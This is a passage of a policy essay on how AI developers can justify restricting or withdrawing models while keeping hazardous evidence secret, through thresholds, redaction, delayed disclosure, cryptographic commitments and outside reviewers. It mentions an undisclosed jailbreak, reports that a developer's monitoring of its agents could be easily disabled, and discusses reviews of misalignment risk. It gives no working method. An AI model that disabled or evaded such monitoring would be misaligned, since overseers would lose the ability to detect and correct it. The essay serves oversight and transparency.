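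A developer could make the same mistake with an AI model. Anthropic knew which prompts to try, so it could check whether other models matched the Fable 5 demonstration. Outside researchers who did not know the prompts could not confirm the danger or show that other models posed it too.

Defenders lose time as well. An administrator who doesn't know how an attack works cannot look for signs that it has already happened, or protect a system the official fix doesn't cover. Well-meaning people may also stumble into a danger because nobody has warned them.

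Secrecy also leaves the decision-maker unable to answer critics. Susan Ehrlich, a retired judge who served on the bird flu board, writes in *H5N1* (Ehrlich, 2014) that confidentiality led to false assumptions, inaccurate leaks and comments from people who could not have read the papers, all of which damaged the board's credibility. Its members could not correct the errors without breaking their promise of confidentiality. Ehrlich still thought that the papers had to stay confidential during the review.

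The public may be most frustrated that it can't tell a real danger from a publicity stunt. Kaminsky had found a serious flaw, but in the first days a boastful researcher with nothing new could have made almost the same announcement. Bostrom, who takes information hazards very seriously, also warns that restrictions on information have often served special interests. He quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who observed that insiders can owe their status and power to their access to secrets. Such people may sincerely overestimate the danger of sharing them.

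So the person holding the secret often underestimates D in the rule, because they cannot know what an outsider would have noticed. This doesn't mean that a developer should publish working attack instructions.

### How often the whole reason is dangerous

Biology has the longest records of people checking information for hazards, and reviewers rarely found any. Rappert (2014) reports in *Why has Not There Been More Research of Concern?* that of 16,000 sampled manuscripts submitted to the American Society for Microbiology's journals, editors sent three for extra security review. The Nature Publishing Group flagged 28 of 74,000 biology submissions between 2005 and 2008 and rejected none of them for that reason.

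These numbers probably understate the danger. Many editors were not looking for it. In one survey that Holtcamp describes, only 7.7 percent of the life-science journals that replied had a written policy on such papers. According to *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*, US policy since 1985 had recognised only open publication and formal classification, so journals almost always published in full.

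The figures also cover ordinary research, most of which has nothing to do with weapons. Developers often restrict an AI model because it could help someone do harm, so a much larger share of their explanations will involve something hazardous. Even then, usually only part of the evidence is hazardous. The bird flu board said what it feared and withheld the methods. Kaminsky told everyone what an attacker could do, but not how. Anthropic said that Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding software flaws, and it didn't need to list unrepaired flaws to say so. Sacks announced the Fable 5 jailbreak without revealing the prompts.

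Explaining other interventions carried no obvious hazard. OpenAI could explain exactly how GPT-4o became sycophantic because nobody can use that knowledge in an attack. Publishing the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed to meet probably wouldn't have helped criminals either, though some of the test questions might have had to stay secret to keep later models from training on them.

But these cases became public, and a developer with a completely unpublishable reason might never have announced its decision. Such a reason would most likely be an idea hazard, where one sentence gives away most of what an attacker needs. In 2001, Australian scientists trying to control the mouse population published a paper on an altered virus that killed even vaccinated mice. Some critics feared that the same approach might work with smallpox. Cutting the laboratory methods from that paper would have helped less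 than cutting them from the bird flu papers, because much of the danger was in the basic idea. If an AI company found that its model had produced an idea like that, it could tell the public that it had stopped the model, but probably not why.

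## Justifying a decision without publishing the hazardous detail

Most developers that stop a model will have some evidence they can publish and some they can't, so they need a way to make the hidden part believable. Every available method requires some trust, but they differ in whom people have to trust and for how long.

### A threshold published in advance

A developer that has set a threshold in advance, as OpenAI did before it delayed Astra, can cite the threshold and the test result without revealing the prompts or software used in the test.

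Outsiders can check that the rule came before the decision and that the company did what it had promised, but they have to trust the company about the test result. Even people who see the evidence may disagree about whether a model has crossed the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

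Companies also change their thresholds. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. A company can have good reasons for an update, such as an old test having become too easy. To show that the change wasn't just convenient, it could publish both wordings and say whether any existing model would have crossed the old threshold.

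A threshold is also a poor justification for a pause if the company may carry on after crossing it, because the threshold then cannot explain why the company stopped. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes an argument about this between Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Calvin objected that the third version of Anthropic's scaling policy had dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

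### Redaction with a stated justification

Another method is to publish the whole document except the dangerous passages, with a note explaining each gap. California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI in force since January 2026, allows a developer to remove what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must "describe the character and justification of the redaction" in the published version, but only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". It must also keep the unredacted information for five years.

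To follow the spirit of this rule, a company might write, "We removed two paragraphs because they describe ways to switch off our monitoring that we have not yet blocked." It could instead write only "Removed for cybersecurity" and claim that more detail would be dangerous.

The rule applies to documents that the law requires developers to publish. According to the law firm ZwillGen, developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified model. OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra, so it would not have had to publish a report for it.

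The security blog rud.is (2026) describes a redaction in Anthropic's August report. The company admitted that its monitoring missed some of its AI agents' work and could be disabled in simple ways. It gave the specific weaknesses only in the unredacted version, to keep them out of search indexes and training data. The writer considered the redaction reasonable, but still a notable gap in transparency.

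Removing dangerous details from a report on safeguards makes the public version more reassuring than the full one, because those details are mostly the safeguards' faults. Even an honest company that removes nothing else will remove mainly bad news. Readers can see that something is missing and read the company's stated reason, but they can't tell how much the missing material would have changed their opinion.

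The law provides some protection against abuse. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk (Mayer Brown, 2025), and the five-year rule lets investigators compare the public text with the original. But they will look only if somebody suspects a problem. Companies can also redact trade secrets, so a redaction may protect profits and have nothing to do with danger.

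Some information goes to the state instead of the public. Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Goodwin (2025) explains that the office may pass these reports to lawmakers and other agencies, but must first consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. Customers who have lost a model learn little from this arrangement, though knowing that officials have more information may reassure them.

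### Publication after a fix

When the danger is temporary, the hazardous details can be published once it has passed. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, normally gives the software's maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. Since July 2025 the team has also announced, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which product has it and when the deadline expires. Outsiders therefore know when they will be able to check the flaw themselves.

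A developer that restricts a model could do the same by saying it will publish its test report 30 days after the maker of the affected software releases a fix. Until then, people have to trust that the flaw is real and that the developer isn't delaying for its own convenience. Details of the flaw may also leak early, as Kaminsky's did.

This method doesn't work for a danger that nobody can fix. If a model can help design a dangerous virus, no software update will make its answers safe to publish. The company could still set a date on which it will either publish more or explain why it can't. That promise is weaker, but outsiders can see whether the company keeps it.

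A promise to publish later also does little for people who need to decide now. If a customer has to choose in May whether to wait for a model or rebuild her product around a rival's, a report published in November won't help her.

### Cryptographic commitments

A company that promises to publish a document later could quietly rewrite it first. A cryptographic commitment made at the time of the promise lets anyone check that the published document is the original.

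It relies on a hash function, a public procedure that turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length, or fingerprint. For example, the common function SHA-256 turns "hello" into 64 characters that begin with 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into 64 unrelated-looking characters that begin with 185f8db3. Anyone can compute a text's fingerprint in an instant, but nobody knows a practical way to recover an unknown text from its fingerprint.

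A commitment takes four steps:

1. The company writes its secret document, m, and generates a long random string, r.
2. It puts the two together and computes their fingerprint, c = H(r, m), where H is the hash function.
3. It publishes c, and keeps r and m secret.
4. When the danger has passed, it publishes r and m. Anyone can compute H(r, m) and see whether the result matches the c published earlier.

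The random string stops people from guessing what the document says. If the document only named one of 5,000 common programs, an attacker could compute all 5,000 fingerprints on a laptop and see which one matched. With the random string, the attacker would have to guess the string too.

A dishonest company might try to prepare two documents with the same fingerprint and choose between them later. With a sound 256-bit function, this would take about 2^128 attempts, or around ten trillion years on a computer making a billion billion attempts a second.

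Anthropic used commitments when it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reports that the company provided them for flaws it had not yet disclosed, as part of a process that gives software makers time to release fixes. More than 99 percent of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched on the day of the announcement. Artificial Intelligence Pulse (2026), an AI news summary site, identifies the hash function as SHA-3, a US government standard.

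Anyone who saved those fingerprints can later check that Anthropic had written a particular report by April. But a match would not prove that the flaw was serious, or that the model had found it without help from an engineer. Until Anthropic publishes a report, readers can't learn anything about its contents from the fingerprint, including whether the flaw is trivial or disastrous.

The commitments therefore could not satisfy the critics who wanted evidence in April. flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos* complained that the 244-page system card lacked a count of previously unknown flaws, a breakdown by severity, a list of flaws that software makers had confirmed and a rate of false alarms. Anthropic could have published most of these without telling attackers where to look, because they are totals. If it did not yet have them, it could safely have said so.

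A company can also cheat by choosing which commitments to open. It could commit to ten different predictions, publish the one that came true and never mention the other nine. To prevent this, it should say in advance how many documents it has committed to and when it will open each one.

Companies could use the same method for their reasons. If Anthropic had committed to an internal memo on the day it decided to restrict Fable 5, it could later have published the memo to show whether it already had the national-security reason it gave after the protests. The memo might still have been insincere, but Anthropic could not have written it in response to the critics.

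### Vetted reviewers

A reviewer can examine the secret evidence immediately, so the public doesn't have to wait for a fix. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It wants outside evaluators to examine this information and publish evidence and conclusions about the risks.

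METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports in this way. In its pilot, it received the redacted and unredacted drafts, asked for more evidence and commented on Anthropic's choice of redactions (METR, 2025). This addresses the main weakness of redaction, because someone outside the company has compared the two versions.

A reviewer may accept a company's conclusion without accepting its argument. In May 2026, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and causing a catastrophe was very low, but considered Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Among other problems, the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR relied instead on its own tests and on the lack of public reports of the model automating any key field.

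The October review shows more clearly how much hidden evidence can matter. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked from Anthropic's internal version of its August report. Examples withheld from the public led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (ones that pursue aims their makers did not intend) was low, as Anthropic claimed. But they thought so mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

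That finding was useful to the public even without the examples. It corrected an impression that the redacted report had left, and it was unflattering to Anthropic, which had the right to veto the review but did not. But readers had to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's, because they could not see how weak the monitoring was or whether they would have drawn the same conclusion from the examples.

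### What a reviewer may publish

The October reviewers agreed on their terms before Anthropic gave METR more access. On 15 October, the company announced that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the team has six members and can publish its conclusions without a company veto. However, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that Anthropic can still require certain sensitive findings to be redacted.

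Anthropic used that power extensively the following month. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That may be a safety reason if faster rivals are more dangerous, but Anthropic would have a good commercial reason to withhold the information even if they weren't.

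The assessment was still more informative than an ordinary redacted document because METR had the right to say whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether METR's findings depended on what was removed. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. In its earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), on a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR had been able to say that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where noted. Readers can compare the two statements and see that they should rely more on METR's word in the later assessment.

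A reviewer who isn't allowed to disclose that text was removed can mislead readers by saying nothing. If a company removes the three most worrying paragraphs from a review and forbids the reviewer to mention it, the remaining text looks as if the reviewer found no serious problems.

### Who chooses and pays the reviewer

Companies have chosen METR as a reviewer, but they don't fund it. METR relies mainly on donations and doesn't take them from employees of leading AI companies, but it accepts significant free use of the companies' models for its research.

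Money is only one source of dependence. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR, and accounting rules would probably disqualify METR as an auditor. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

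METR's published criticisms are evidence that it doesn't simply approve whatever it reads. But they don't show how it would behave if it had to say that Anthropic should stop selling its best model, which would strain the relationship far more. Gyges's objection about authority also remains, because a company can ignore a reviewer with no power to make it act. A regulator could reduce these problems by choosing the reviewer, charging companies for the work and guaranteeing access for a fixed period. But the reviewer would then depend on the regulator and be badly placed to judge an order like the one in June.

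Each additional reader could leak the secret. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and its staff refer to unreleased models only by code names. Even so, it disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. In March attackers stole a key for using public models, and in May they probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but considered both near-misses.

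### Cleared advocates in court

Reviewers assess the evidence, but they don't represent the people who lose by a decision. Some courts appoint a lawyer to do so.

Britain wanted to deport Karamjit Singh Chahal, a Sikh activist, as a threat to national security. In 1996 the European Court of Human Rights found that he had no effective way to challenge the secret case against him. Parliament then created the Special Immigration Appeals Commission, where security-cleared lawyers called "special advocates" read the secret evidence and argue for the person appealing in closed hearings. They can argue that the evidence is unreliable, or that the government could safely disclose more of it.

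The main weakness of special advocates is that after reading the secret evidence, they generally cannot discuss the case with the person they are helping unless the court allows it. Suppose the evidence puts a man at a meeting in Leeds on 3 March. He might have a hospital record from that day, but his advocate cannot ask him about it without revealing the allegation. Special advocates also struggle to find expert witnesses who can see the material, and the public still doesn't learn what persuaded the judge.

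In 2009 Britain's highest court limited the use of secret evidence against AF, a man under a control order, which restricted the movements and contacts of terrorism suspects. The judges held that the government had to tell him enough about the allegations for him to instruct his advocate effectively, even if the detailed evidence stayed secret. The government revoked the order instead of telling him more, so secrecy had helped keep in place a restriction that the government would not defend under fairer rules.

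An AI company or its customers could use such an advocate to challenge a government order. In June 2026 Anthropic had at least heard about the jailbreak by phone, but Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued, had no access to the evidence. A cleared advocate with technical help could have asked for Legion whether other public models produced the same result. The court would still have needed the power to review the order, and Congress has exempted export controls from much of the usual review.

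### Whether an endorsement persuades people

There is very little experimental evidence that an outside endorsement makes people accept a decision when the reasons for it stay hidden. In a good test, researchers would tell all participants that a company had withdrawn a model for secret reasons, and tell a random half that an independent reviewer had seen the evidence and agreed with the decision. The participants would need to be people who had lost something they used.

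The closest experiments are de Fine Licht's study of perceived openness, in which outsiders vouched for the process, and the Finnish euthanasia study, in which experts made some of the recommendations. Both suggest that an endorsement might help, but neither tested a reviewer's verdict on secret evidence. The best real-world example is still Ptacek's change of mind about the flaw Kaminsky found. Ptacek was a known critic, which probably made his endorsement more convincing than a friend's.

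### One withdrawal, explained to three audiences

Suppose a company sells a coding model to 4,000 businesses. In a policy published last June, it promised to withdraw any model that breaks into widely used, fully updated software without human help more than once in 20 attempts. On 3 May its testers find that the model can break into a program many hospitals use for patient records, through a flaw nobody has reported. It succeeds in 7 of 20 attempts, and the company withdraws the model the next day.

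The program's name and the prompts are hazardous. The company gives them immediately to the program's maker, who needs them to write a fix, but leaves them out of its email to customers because a message to 4,000 businesses would soon leak.

| Layer | The public | Affected users | The reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | "We withdrew the model at 6 p.m. on 4 May." | The same, by email, with instructions for switching to an older model | A record of who decided, and when |
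| Reasons | "It broke into widely used software without human help, which crosses the limit in our policy." | The same, plus "We have not found any fault in the code it wrote for you." | The program, the flaw and the alternatives that managers considered |
| Supporting evidence | "It succeeded in 7 of 20 attempts. Our limit is 1." The company also publishes a fingerprint of the full test report. | The same | The report, prompts and logs, the model's running costs, and permission to repeat the test |
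| Ending condition | "We will release a corrected version when it succeeds no more than once in 20 new attempts, which the reviewer will design." | The same, plus a monthly progress report | Designs the new test and keeps it secret from the company until the model is ready |
| Later disclosure | "We will publish the report 30 days after a fix is available. If there is no fix by 1 November, we will explain the delay." | The same | Can tell the public if the company misses the date |

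A customer who suspects that the company just wanted to save money can see that the policy is nearly a year old and read the reviewer's opinion of the running costs. In a few months, she can also check the report against its fingerprint. None of this restores her access to the model, and until she can check the report, she has to trust the reviewer.

The reviewer might also find a mistake. Suppose the testers had accidentally left a password where the model could read it in five of the seven successful attempts. The two valid successes are still over the limit, so the withdrawal is still justified under the company's own rule. But the company has told the public that the model succeeded seven times, and the reviewer must be free to publish the correct number even if the company would prefer to wait.
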